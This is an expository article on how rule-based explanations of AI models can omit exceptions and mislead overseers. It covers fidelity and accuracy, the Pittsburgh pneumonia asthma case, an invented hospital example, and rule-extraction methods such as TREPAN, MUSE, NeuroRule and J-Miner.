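# Faithfulness and omitted exceptions in rule-based explanations of AI decisions

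## What a rule-based explanation is and what it can leave out

A rule-based explanation describes what an AI model decides in a few if-then statements that a person can read. Each statement gives a set of conditions and the decision the model makes when they hold. These explanations are useful because the model may be a neural network, or several hundred decision trees that vote on each case, and inspecting the parts of either reveals little about its decisions. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) lists developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected by the decisions among those who need such explanations.

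An overseer is a person who approves, reviews or audits the model's decisions, or who can stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, written partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for people to oversee high-risk systems. A rule-based explanation short enough for an overseer to read usually gets some of the model's decisions wrong, and the overseer may never find out which.

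### Rules and rule sets

A rule has one or more conditions, all of which must hold, and one decision. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two sample rules from work at the University of Pittsburgh. If the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. If systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk. The group wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital, ideally with a model simple enough for a physician to work through on paper.

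A single rule usually applies to only some of the patients, so a rule set combines several and adds a default for cases that no rule covers. The choice of default can change a patient's label. The Pittsburgh group chose "high risk" because labelling every patient high risk would have cost less than labelling every patient low risk. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) uses the most common class instead. About nine in ten of the Pittsburgh patients survived, so that convention would have labelled the same uncovered patient low risk.

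Coverage and precision describe how a single rule relates to a model. Coverage is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those cases in which the model's decision matches the rule's. For a rule "if A then B", Pedreschi and colleagues write precision as the conditional probability P(B | A) and call it confidence. A case that meets the conditions but gets a different decision is a counterexample. One counterexample among a thousand covered cases leaves precision at 99.9%, which many users would accept. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) sets a stricter standard, global consistency, which requires every possible case that meets the conditions to get the stated decision.

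The Pittsburgh rules were themselves the model, so they could be medically wrong but could not misdescribe the model. The explanations discussed here come from fitting rules to the decisions of a separate model that nobody can read. These rules form a second, simpler predictor, whose predictions can differ from the model's.

### Global and local explanations

A global explanation is a set of rules meant to describe all of a model's decisions, while a local explanation is a rule meant to account for one decision. Pedreschi and colleagues show two local rules for the same applicant in a German credit data set. One method produces a rule based on a "critical" credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. Another produces a rule based on the same credit history, a small loan, home ownership and the absence of other debtors. Both rules may be true of the model, because neither applies to anyone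 who fails its conditions.

A local rule is easier to get right because its scope is narrower. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which explains models that classify the points of a network, only the explanations of single points come with a guarantee, not the global rules. But local rules can also have exceptions. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* found that the rules from Anchors, a well-known local method, often failed global consistency.

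Global explanations have a harder standard to meet. *CFIRE* (2025), a method that merges local explanations into a global rule set, is designed to produce a small number of rules that agree with the model and apply to as many cases as possible, but these aims conflict. Pedreschi and colleagues complained that global rule sets were often either too crude to represent the model well or too complex to read, and results from August 2026 suggest that this is still a problem. On an artificial benchmark with a few built-in patterns, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* reports a perfect match with six rules. On Cora, a standard collection of scientific papers linked by citations, the same method needed 77 rules and still disagreed with the model on more than 9% of cases. The older method in the comparison needed 318 rules and disagreed on about 21%.

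### Fidelity and accuracy

The share of cases on which the rules and the model give the same answer is the fidelity of the rules. Accuracy is the share of cases on which an answer is correct. Write M(x) for the model's decision on a case x, R(x) for the decision under the rules and y(x) for the correct decision. Then:

- fidelity is the share of cases with R(x) = M(x);
- the model's accuracy is the share with M(x) = y(x);
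- the rules' accuracy is the share with R(x) = y(x).

*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) defines fidelity as how closely the rules' predictions match the model's. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) measures this with the usual accuracy formulas, replacing the true labels with the model's predictions.

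Rules that copy a bad model perfectly have full fidelity but poor accuracy. Rules can also be right where the model is wrong, which raises their accuracy and lowers their fidelity. This is an improvement for someone who wants a readable replacement for the model, but it is a hazard for an overseer, because the model still makes the decisions and the overseer is reading a better policy than the one in force.

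Bonasera and Carrizosa also judge rules by fidelity when the rules are meant to explain a model's predictions, and by accuracy when they are meant to replace the model. They add that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles compared methods on predictive performance and neglected fidelity, so an overseer can learn little from a good accuracy score in that literature about whether the rules describe the model.

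Rules can also match a model's outputs without matching how the model produces them. Bonasera and Carrizosa treat this second kind of match separately, as internal fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that rules with high fidelity to a model's outputs can lead people to trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked.

### The omitted exception

An omitted exception is a describable group of cases in which the model departs from the stated rules and the explanation leaves this out. For example, if the model departs from the rules for every elderly patient with asthma, adding one sentence would correct the explanation. But when the departures are scattered across cases with nothing in common, all anyone can add is a warning about how often they happen.

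The Pittsburgh project came close to a real example of this. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

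The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The asthma problem alone would not have ruled them out, because the team had several ways to correct it. The team worried because nobody could tell which other patterns of the same kind a network had learned. For instance, they imagined a network that treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

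Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's data sets to train a readable model, which shows the effect of each variable as a graph. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) names heart disease alongside chest pain and says the team believes the old network had learned both patterns. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule program had produced no rule about either.

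Caruana believes this but did not test it on the old network. The parallel is also imperfect, because the rules came from the patient data, not from the network's decisions. Even so, anyone who had used the readable rules as a guide to the network would have corrected the asthma problem and missed the rest.

### An invented hospital

The following hospital is an invention, figures included. A model decides for 10,000 pneumonia patients whether to admit them or send them home. Its overseers have one explanation:

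*If under 65 with normal blood pressure, send home; otherwise admit.*

The model's decisions differ from this explanation in three non-overlapping groups of patients: some patients with fever, older patients with asthma, and patients whose record has no blood pressure reading. Its decisions match the explanation for all other patients. The table also lists younger patients with asthma, for whom the rule and the model give the same decision.

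| Patients | Number | Under the rule | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, under 65, normal blood pressure | 300 | send home | admit |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 80 | admit | send home |
| Asthma, under 65, normal blood pressure | 120 | send home | send home |
| No blood pressure reading | 20 | admit | send home |

The model sends home all 200 asthma patients but contradicts the rule on only 80 of them, all elderly. Even a complete list of disagreements would therefore include only those 80, and a reader could easily wrongly conclude that the problem is age rather than asthma.

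The Pittsburgh data make the example of the 20 patients without a reading plausible. Caruana and colleagues found that the records used the code 0 both for measurements nobody had taken and for those staff had assumed to be normal. Heart rate was coded 0 for 91% of patients. For one blood test, their model predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had it, apparently because doctors tend to skip the test when a patient looks well. A model trained on such records could treat a missing value as a sign of low risk. Evaluations can also exclude cases of this kind. Bonasera and Carrizosa discarded samples with missing values from their tabular data, so their fidelity scores do not reflect them.

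An overseer who has only the rule cannot see any of these groups. Finding a disagreement requires both the model's decision and the rule's decision for the same patient, and the explanation supplies only the rule's. The overseer also can't tell from the wording where to look, because the rule doesn't mention fever or asthma. Patients without a reading fall under "otherwise" and receive a definite decision, so there is no visible gap to ask about. A fidelity score printed under the rule would show how common disagreements are, but not which patients they affect.

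The rule also makes reasonable medical sense, so people are less likely to challenge it. The asthma rule of the 1990s was visible and looked wrong even to people without medical training. Caruana recalls that it surprised the team training the models, who asked the doctors about it and learned that the pattern was probably real and how treatment could explain it. Under the invented explanation, a 70-year-old with asthma is admitted to hospital, as a doctor would want. The user study *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that laypeople based their trust in a model on how faithful the explanation was to it, while domain experts based theirs on how well the explanation fitted their own knowledge. If hospital doctors behave like the experts in that study, they will tend to accept this rule because they agree with it.

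### Three tasks of an overseer

The information an overseer has besides the rule depends on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight can happen at different stages of a system's life and that overseeing a running system means monitoring it and intervening. Gaube and colleagues divide their framework into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. For explanations, the useful division is between approving a model before use, reviewing single decisions and auditing past ones.

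**Approving a model before use.** The hospital board that approves the model has the explanation and any test results it requests. From these it must judge what the model will decide for kinds of patients who have not yet arrived. Lakkaraju and Bastani recommend global explanations for this purpose, particularly when the model will decide without human involvement. The board needs an explanation that lists the important exceptions, or at least some evidence that someone searched for them. Approval covers every later decision, so an exception missed at this stage can affect many patients. In the invented hospital, the board would approve the model believing that it admits elderly asthmatics, when it actually sends them home.

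A doctor reviewing a model's decision about one patient needs a local explanation, which tells her why the model decided as it did and whether the rule she has been given holds for patients like this one. Suppose she has only the global rule. If the model sends home a 70-year-old with asthma, she can see that the decision contradicts the rule and overrule the model, but she cannot tell whether asthma or something else in the chart led to the decision. If the patient is a 40-year-old with asthma, the rule and the decision agree, so nothing prompts her to look again, although Caruana and colleagues stress that asthmatics run a much higher risk without hospital care.

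An auditor can later apply the rule to every past patient and compare the results with the model's decisions. If the records are adequate, this can reveal groups of patients for whom the two differ. The auditor needs the inputs as the model received them, including blank fields, and the explanation that overseers had at the time. Asthma will show up as a pattern only if the records have a field for it. In the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, safety officers review such patterns, and a governance committee can then restrict the AI tool to certain patient groups. A doctor who corrects one scan at a time may never see the evidence for such a restriction. The 20 patients without a blood pressure reading could be spread over many months and many reviewers, so that each reviewer sees one of them or none.

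Patient outcomes can also mislead an auditor. Asthmatics did well in the Pittsburgh records because hospitals had treated them aggressively, so an auditor who checked a model's predictions against those records would have marked "low risk" as correct for most of them.

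## Extracting rules from models that use named features

Models that make decisions about people often take named features as input, such as age, blood pressure or income. A rule's conditions can use the same names, so these models are the easiest to describe in rules. Most extraction methods follow the same basic procedure, and nearly every step can drop an exception.

### The common procedure

The procedure starts with a set of cases, usually the model's training data. Someone runs the model on each case and replaces the correct answer with the model's decision. In the invented hospital, a patient whom the model sent home is labelled "send home", whatever happened to her afterwards. An ordinary learning program then fits a small decision tree or rule set to the relabelled cases. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* does this with CART, a standard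 program for growing decision trees, and explains that relabelling is useful because rules fitted to the model's outputs can match the model substantially better than rules fitted to the true answers.

A decision tree applies one test at each branching point. Each path from the top of the tree to a final answer is a rule, and its conditions are the test results along the way. A tree that grows without limits has too many paths to read. To shorten it, the program can prune the tree as a last step, removing branches or conditions that add little to its agreement with the model, or the developer can cap the number of rules and conditions in advance.

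Some of the cases can be artificial, because the model will return a decision for any input. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik used this in TREPAN, a 1996 method for explaining trained neural networks that was the starting point for much of this work. The lower branches of a decision tree normally rest on little data, since every question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN therefore requires a minimum number of cases before it chooses a question. If there are too few, it generates new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to that question and has the network label them.

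TREPAN next extends the highest-scoring unfinished branch, which is the one with the most cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch's score is the share of all cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the two disagree. In the invented hospital, the branch for younger patients with normal blood pressure contains the 300 fever patients and scores 0.03. All other patients together score 0.01. If the tree's size were tightly capped, it would include the fever exception but omit the asthma exception.

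### Querying the model or reading its internals

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) gives the field's terms for three kinds of method: "pedagogical" methods ignore the network's internal structure, "decompositional" methods derive rules from it, and "eclectic" methods combine the two. Pedagogical methods work on any model, including one that a vendor keeps secret. Methods that use the internal structure need full access to the model, but their rules may reflect how it reaches a decision.

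An ensemble of decision trees is the convenient case, because its internals are already rules. Bonasera and Carrizosa treat every path in every tree as a candidate, so 500 trees that each ask at most three questions in a row supply up to 4,000 candidates. An integer program then decides which to keep. It gives each candidate a variable that is 1 if the rule stays and 0 if it goes, and it maximises

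λ · (stability of the kept rules) − (1 − λ) · (loss of the kept rules),

with λ set to 0.5 in the experiments. A rule is stable if its conditions recur throughout the ensemble. For yes-or-no decisions, its loss is the number of training cases it covers that fall outside its majority class. The program may keep only a fixed number of rules, and every training case must fall under exactly one of them.

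That last requirement prevents gaps and conflicts on the training data, but a new case can still meet several rules or none. If it meets several, the rule that covered the most training data applies. An exception is narrower than the rule it qualifies, so whenever a new patient meets both, the general rule applies and the exception is ignored.

The loss also counts errors against the true labels, so rules are selected without being compared with the ensemble's own decisions. Across 14 data sets, the extracted lists of at most four rules disagreed with the ensemble on an average of 10.7% of test cases. SIRUS, a competing method, disagreed on 5.4%, although its rules shared conditions with only 6.4% of the trees, compared with 35.5% for the integer program. Sharing conditions with more of the trees therefore did not guarantee closer agreement with the ensemble's decisions.

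Neural networks contain no ready-made rules, so xDNN(ASP), from January 2026, builds them one layer at a time. It runs the training data through the network and records the number each internal node passes on, called its activation. A rule-learning program, C5.0, then looks for conditions on the last internal layer that predict the answer. Next, it looks for conditions on the previous layer that predict when the first ones hold, and it repeats this step until it reaches the input features.

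Trieu and Son illustrate this with a small network that learned to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. C5.0 finds that the output is 0 when a certain node in the second internal layer is at or below −0.372. Its value falls in that range when a node in the first layer is at or below 0.223 or above 0.746. Those two conditions correspond to both inputs being 0 and both being 1. The chain of rules reproduces what the network learned and shows the intermediate steps.

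The tests used two artificial data sets of this kind, with ten features of which two or three mattered. On the easier one, the best network was right on 96.3% of cases and its rules on 94%. On the harder one, a network with 91.9% accuracy produced rules with 83.4%. Trieu and Son call the ratio of these accuracies "fidelity", but it does not measure how often the rules and the network give the same answer. On the harder data, the network was wrong on 8.1% of cases and the rules on 16.6%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 8.5% of cases, if the rules were wrong wherever the network was, to 24.7%, if they were never wrong on the same case.

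The labels at the top of the chain are again the true ones from the training data. The extracted program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye. They recommend it for analysis, such as finding internal nodes that contribute little. In one test they cut a network from 128 internal nodes to 10 without losing accuracy. This helps engineers, but an approval board would still need something shorter.

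### MUSE

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, explicitly trade fidelity against length. Their method, MUSE, only queries the model. It produces explanations with two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as "if 65 or over", and inner rules give the model's decisions within that group, such as "if asthma, send home; if no asthma, admit". If several rules apply to a case, the explanation uses the one that agrees with the model most often. If none applies, it uses a default decision.

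MUSE first lists candidate conditions and then searches for the combination with the best score. Leaving out constants that keep every term positive, the score is

a · cover − b · disagreement − c · predicates − d · rule overlap − e · feature overlap

where the letters are adjustable weights and:

- cover is the number of cases that meet at least one rule;
- disagreement is a count, rule by rule, of the covered cases that the model decides differently;
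- predicates are single conditions, and an outer condition counts again for every inner rule beneath it;
- rule overlap is the number of extra rules that cases meet beyond their first;
- feature overlap is the number of features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule.

There are also hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 7 conditions in any one clause and 5 outer groups.

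Finding the best combination exactly is computationally intractable, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees roughly a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because an empty rule set can exceed it. An empty set has no disagreements, conditions or overlaps, so it gets the maximum score on four of the five terms. With equal weights and the constants included, that is at least half of the best possible score. The experiments are better evidence for the method. On about 33,000 health records, MUSE's rules for a five-layer network reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while competing methods needed at least twenty.

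A user can also ask MUSE to organise the rules around chosen features. The search then draws its outer conditions only from those features, and the penalty on feature overlap makes it less likely to reuse them in the inner rules. A doctor who picks exercise and smoking gets one block of rules for patients who smoke and do not exercise, another for those who do both, and so on. An overseer in the invented hospital could pick asthma and might see at once that the model sends patients with asthma home.

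But she would need to suspect asthma before she asked, and she still might not get an answer. The tuning procedure for the weights accepts explanations that cover 95% of cases, and asthma patients make up 2% of the hospital's cases, so the search could satisfy her request with a single block for patients without asthma and leave those with asthma to the default.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people could use the rules. In a study with 33 participants, those who saw MUSE's standard explanation answered 94.5% of questions correctly, taking an average of 160 seconds each. Scores for the two competing formats were 89.2% and 83.7%, and answers took longer. A further 11 participants, who saw explanations organised around the features in each question, reached 98.3% in 78 seconds. But the researchers marked the answers against the explanation, so a participant who correctly read a rule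 that misdescribed the network still scored a point. The study therefore measures how readable the rules are and does not show what people learned about the model.

### Where exceptions disappear

Many programs consider a condition only if at least a certain number of cases, called the minimum support, meet it. Lakkaraju and colleagues set it at 1% of cases. Bonasera and Carrizosa discarded rules below a threshold that they tuned between 0.1% and 1% in their regression tests, where the model predicts a number. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's model sets the minimum support at 250 of the 10,000 patients.

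| Candidate condition | Patients | Minimum 250 | Minimum 100 (1%) | Minimum 10 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, under 65, normal blood pressure | 300 | kept | kept | kept |
| Asthma | 200 | discarded | kept | kept |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 80 | discarded | discarded | kept |
| No blood pressure reading | 20 | discarded | discarded | kept |

If a rule must cover at least 250 patients, no rule can include asthma, because any combination that includes it covers at most 200. Thresholds also appeal to programmers because once a condition falls below the minimum, the program can skip every longer combination that contains it.

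The surviving explanation is: *If under 65 with normal blood pressure and no fever, send home; otherwise admit.* It disagrees with the model on 100 patients, compared with 400 for the original rule, so fidelity, the usual measure, rises from 96% to 99%. But the 300 disagreements it removes were the safer kind, in which the model admitted patients whom the original rule would send home. In the remaining 100, the model sends patients home while the overseers believe it admits them. Measuring fidelity separately within each group would show this.

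Minimum support makes statistical sense when a program learns from real-world data, because twenty patients are too few to show how a disease behaves, and a rule based on them may be noise. This reason is much weaker when the program learns from a model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a developer can construct as many more patients without a blood pressure reading as needed and have the model label them. TREPAN did something similar in 1996 when it generated extra inputs for branches that few examples reached. A developer who keeps a high threshold when explaining a model is usually saving computing time or the reader's attention, and could say so in the explanation.

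MUSE's two levels partly avoid the problem. Its threshold applies to the outer and inner conditions separately, so at 1% it can put "asthma" (200 patients) under "65 or over" and describe a group of 80. It still can't use the missing reading as a condition.

MUSE's scoring can also keep a correct exception out of the explanation. Suppose an explanation already contains the rule "65 or over, admit", and the search tests adding "65 or over with asthma, send home". The new rule is right about all 80 patients it applies to, but MUSE counts disagreements rule by rule, so the broad rule's 80 errors stay in the total. The addition increases predicates and overlap but not cover, because these patients already had a rule. The score therefore falls, and the search rejects the exception.

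Including it raises the score only if MUSE also adds "no asthma" to the broad rule. Together, the two changes remove 80 disagreements and add three conditions, which improves the score at equal weights. But the search inserts one rule at a time. Narrowing the broad rule first removes 80 disagreements and 80 covered patients, which cancel out, and adds one condition. Either change alone therefore lowers the score, and the search can stop before it finds the pair.

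Rule extraction is harder when the data have very many features. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* describes models that predict personality from Facebook "likes", where the average user had liked 170 of 55,814 possible pages. Almost any condition about a single page therefore covers very few people. Grouping pages into broader categories and writing rules about those categories improved fidelity. However, if the model treats one page differently from the rest of its category, no rule about the category can express that difference.

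### Rules that do better than the model

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) reports that rules extracted from a neural network can be more accurate than the network itself. Its evolutionary method starts with a population of 100 rule sets, scores each by how often it agrees with the network, and recombines and alters the better ones over 200 generations. When several rules apply to one patient, each adds its weight to the total for its decision, and the highest total determines the outcome.

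They tested it on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. To see how well the rules work on unfamiliar patients, they trained each network only on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range and kept the extreme patients for testing. The table gives the accuracies for training on the middle 80%. The last column is the gap between the rules' accuracy and the network's, which is the smallest share of extreme patients on which the two can disagree.

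| Data | Network, familiar | Rules, familiar | Network, extreme | Rules, extreme | Minimum disagreement, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 15.0% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 5.2% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 0.8% |

They repeated this with the middle 90% and 95%. Over the nine combinations, the rules beat the network on extreme patients in seven.

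This helps prediction. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the original labels and that short rules pick up patterns that carry over to new patients.

The rules are more accurate than the network, which makes them a worse explanation of it because they hide its mistakes. Of every 100 extreme breast cancer samples, the network misjudges about 24 and the rules about 9, so the rules are right where the network is wrong on at least 15. The rules therefore omit the network's weakness on extreme cases, which is the kind of exception an overseer most needs to know about.

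Kodavanti and colleagues conclude from their results that black-box networks "can be made explainable". The evidence is weak because the tables compare the rules and the network only on accuracy. Agreement between the two can be calculated only for the familiar breast cancer samples. The network made no errors on these, so the rules differed from it on the 5.3% they got wrong.

A variant of the method also rewards rule sets for having few conditions. With the breast cancer network above, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5, while accuracy on familiar samples stayed at 94.7%. The count fell from 132.4 to 7 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues explain that long rule sets include conditions for outliers and noise, while short ones must keep to the dominant patterns. Their argument is sound for predicting disease, but if the network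 has learned the noise, the noise is part of how it decides, and an explanation with one or two conditions is too short to include it.

Kodavanti and colleagues' last experiment covers the case where the training data is no longer available. They drew random values for each feature within its known range, had the network label the results, and evolved rules from those. The rules' accuracy usually fell. On the extreme breast cancer samples, it fell from 90.9% to 86.7%, closer to the network's own 75.9%. They attribute the loss to the new rules copying the network's poor decisions in regions where training data had been sparse. If they are right, the less accurate rules may explain the network better.

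Random inputs could also help with rare groups. If a program drew "asthma" or "no asthma" with equal chances, about 5,000 of 10,000 invented patients would have asthma, compared with the hospital's 200, and the condition would pass any threshold discussed here. However, many of the invented patients could not exist, and covering them takes up part of the rules' limited length. A program that draws only numbers within the normal range would also never produce a blank field, so it would miss the patients without a blood pressure reading.

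### Conflicting and redundant rules

A rule set can also mislead because of how its rules interact. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked the output of several widely used toolkits for conflicts and redundancy. Two rules conflict if they give different decisions and some possible case meets the conditions of both. A condition or a whole rule is redundant if deleting it does not change which cases receive each decision. They tested for both defects with a logic solver, which can search all possible cases, not just those in the data. They also gave the solver basic facts about the features so that it would not report conflicts based on impossible cases, such as a length that is both equal to 17 and greater than 30.

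About half of all pairs of rules with different decisions could conflict in rule sets from Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, compared with 99% in those from Boomer, a library whose rules vote. Siala and colleagues expected this of Boomer because it gets its accuracy from overlapping votes.

These figures seem to contradict the MUSE experiments, which found overlap of only 1% to 2%, because the two studies measured different things. Lakkaraju and colleagues looked at patients in their data, while Siala and colleagues checked whether any possible patient could meet both rules. Two rules can conflict for a future patient even if they never did for a patient in the data.

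Suppose the hospital's explanation contained the rules "if 65 or over, admit" and "if asthma, send home". Both apply to a 70-year-old with asthma, but a reader who finds one has no reason to look for the other, so her answer depends on which she sees first. The procedure for resolving such conflicts varies by method. MUSE applies the rule that agrees with the model more often, and the integer program applies the one with the wider coverage. Unless the explanation includes the procedure, she cannot work out what the rules jointly predict. Even if it does, she cannot take one rule as sufficient grounds for a decision without checking all the others. Siala and colleagues show that if a rule built from exact feature values conflicts with no other, its conditions are enough to determine the rule set's answer. They argue that without that assurance, working out sufficient grounds by hand is unrealistic.

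Decision trees cannot contain conflicts, since every case follows a single path, but they do contain redundant conditions. The study found them in at least 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. In those trees, an average of a third of all conditions could be removed because other rules with the same decision already covered the cases this would add. Trees from a program that searches for the optimal tree had fewer redundant conditions. Whole rules were seldom redundant, except in Boomer's output.

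A redundant condition makes a rule longer and misleads the reader. Someone who reads "if under 65, with normal blood pressure and no fever, send home" will infer that fever changes the decision. If another rule sends the same patients home when they do have a fever, the reader has inferred an exception that does not exist.

An auditor can use conflicts between rules to find errors in them. The model gives a single decision for any case, so when two rules conflict, at least one of them is wrong about the model for every case they share. A solver can find such a case from the rules alone, and querying the model once then shows which rule is wrong for that case. Siala and colleagues ran their check on collections of local rules from Anchors and found conflicts for all twelve combinations of model and data set. In each combination, between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with different decisions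 conflicted.

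## Extracting rules from language models

Unlike a hospital record, a text has no named features for a rule to use. Extracting rules for how a language model treats texts therefore requires finding conditions to write the rules with and then naming those conditions, and readers may misinterpret the names.

Rules work badly when their conditions are the words of the text, the obvious choice. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) fitted rules to six small language models, each of which makes one yes-or-no judgement about a text, such as whether it is toxic. Rules that used 16 words per task matched the models' decisions on 71.7% of texts on average. Always giving the more common answer would have matched about 54%. Other methods take their conditions from the model's internal activations, from descriptions written by a second language model, or from the documents a system retrieves before it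 answers.

### Finding variables inside a classifier

J-Miner, from August 2026, explains classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on one task. The main tests used a separate fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, for each task.

J-Miner first looks for variables in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or word fragment in the text. It uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to convert each list into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. The lens estimates how a change in a middle layer carries through to the last layer, where a language model normally turns its numbers into words. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring entries at each position in the last ten layers. The variable "bad" is on if "bad" appears anywhere among these entries, and off otherwise. J-Miner excludes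 the task's own label words, such as "toxic", because a rule that a text is toxic if "toxic" is on would explain little.

It then ranks the variables by the share of texts in one predicted class where the variable is on, minus the share in the other class. If "bad" were on in 60% of the reviews that the classifier called negative and in 10% of those it called positive, the difference would be 0.5. Gao and colleagues prove that this also ranks the variables by how well each could reproduce the classifier's decisions by itself, if both classes count equally.

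Ranking variables one at a time can miss exceptions. A cue that reverses the meaning of praise might appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so its gap would be near zero and the rules would omit it. J-Miner also drops any variable that is on in fewer than 3% of texts, a cutoff that would have excluded asthma in the invented hospital, where 2% of patients had it.

Finally, J-Miner fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's decisions, as in the usual extraction procedure. One is a scorecard, which starts from a fixed number, adds a positive or negative weight for each variable that is on, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. The other is a logical rule that joins up to five conditions with "and" and "or". The table gives the fidelity of each on texts J-Miner had not used for fitting.

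| Task | Scorecard, 1 variable | Scorecard, 16 variables | Logical rule, up to 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 83.3% |
| Sentiment of short posts | 69.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% |

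A person can read the logical rule directly, but using the scorecard requires adding up as many as 16 weights. The rule's fidelity is under three points lower on average, but about six points lower on film reviews and sarcasm. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues also tested models from other families and sizes, up to about 4 billion parameters, and the scorecards reached between 77.3% and 95.3%. These are all small models making one narrow judgement, so the results provide little evidence about whether short rules could describe a large general-purpose model.

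### What the names refer to

When the variable "amazing" is on, the word "amazing" is usually not in the text. Averaged over the six tasks, a variable's word was present for only 9.8% of activations, and for toxicity, only 1.5%. In the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" activated on "soooo", though the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. In one comment that the classifier labeled toxic, "hate" activated on "dark" and "shameless".

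Gao and colleagues caution that the names label events in the readout and do not carry their ordinary meanings. "Not bad" in one of their rules means only that "bad" was missing from the highest-scoring entries. When "hate" pushes a comment towards "toxic", the classifier may be responding to gloomy adjectives as well as hatred, though an overseer could reasonably conclude that it responds to hatred alone.

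The rules' fidelity also depends mostly on the unexpected activations, those whose matching word does not appear in the text. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules using only these activations, mean fidelity was 88.6%, almost unchanged. Using only activations whose matching word did appear, it fell to 63.3%. A simpler lens without the Jacobian step had slightly higher fidelity than J-Miner's on four tasks (90.8% against 89.9%), but only 24 of its 64 variable names were complete English words, compared with 63 of 64 for J-Miner's, so high fidelity does not guarantee good names.

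Some evidence suggests that the variables point to words the classifier uses. For each suitable text, the researchers took the active variable with the largest weight, deleted the words where it was active, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in about 61% of texts, averaged over the tasks, compared with about 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" from the toxic comment reversed the classifier's decision.

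Another of their experiments shows that a fidelity score is a poor measure of whether the stated evidence is accurate. They kept the scorecards but replaced the variables' true states with guesses by a separate small model that saw only the text. On average, the guesses were wrong for about four of the 16 variables, yet mean fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained the small model to match the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose to 93.3% while the guesses got slightly worse, so an overseer who chose the explanation with the highest fidelity would have picked the least faithful account of the evidence. Most of the wrong guesses pushed the total towards the classifier's answer.

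### When the classifier is wrong

An overseer looking for errors needs rules that match the classifier on the cases it gets wrong. The classifiers made 281 errors on the 3,300 test texts, and the 16-variable scorecards reproduced 186 of them, or 66.2%. The published figures imply that the scorecards reproduced 90% of the correct classifications.

The rules reproduced 66.2% of the errors, a modest result given that a coin toss would have reproduced half. On the other 95 errors, the rules gave the correct answer, so an overseer with only the rules would see no sign of a problem.

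As a control, Gao and colleagues also kept the same 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions. The refitted rules reproduced 179 of the classifier's 281 errors (63.7%), only seven fewer than the original rules. Their overall fidelity was 88.7%, against 88.8% for the originals.

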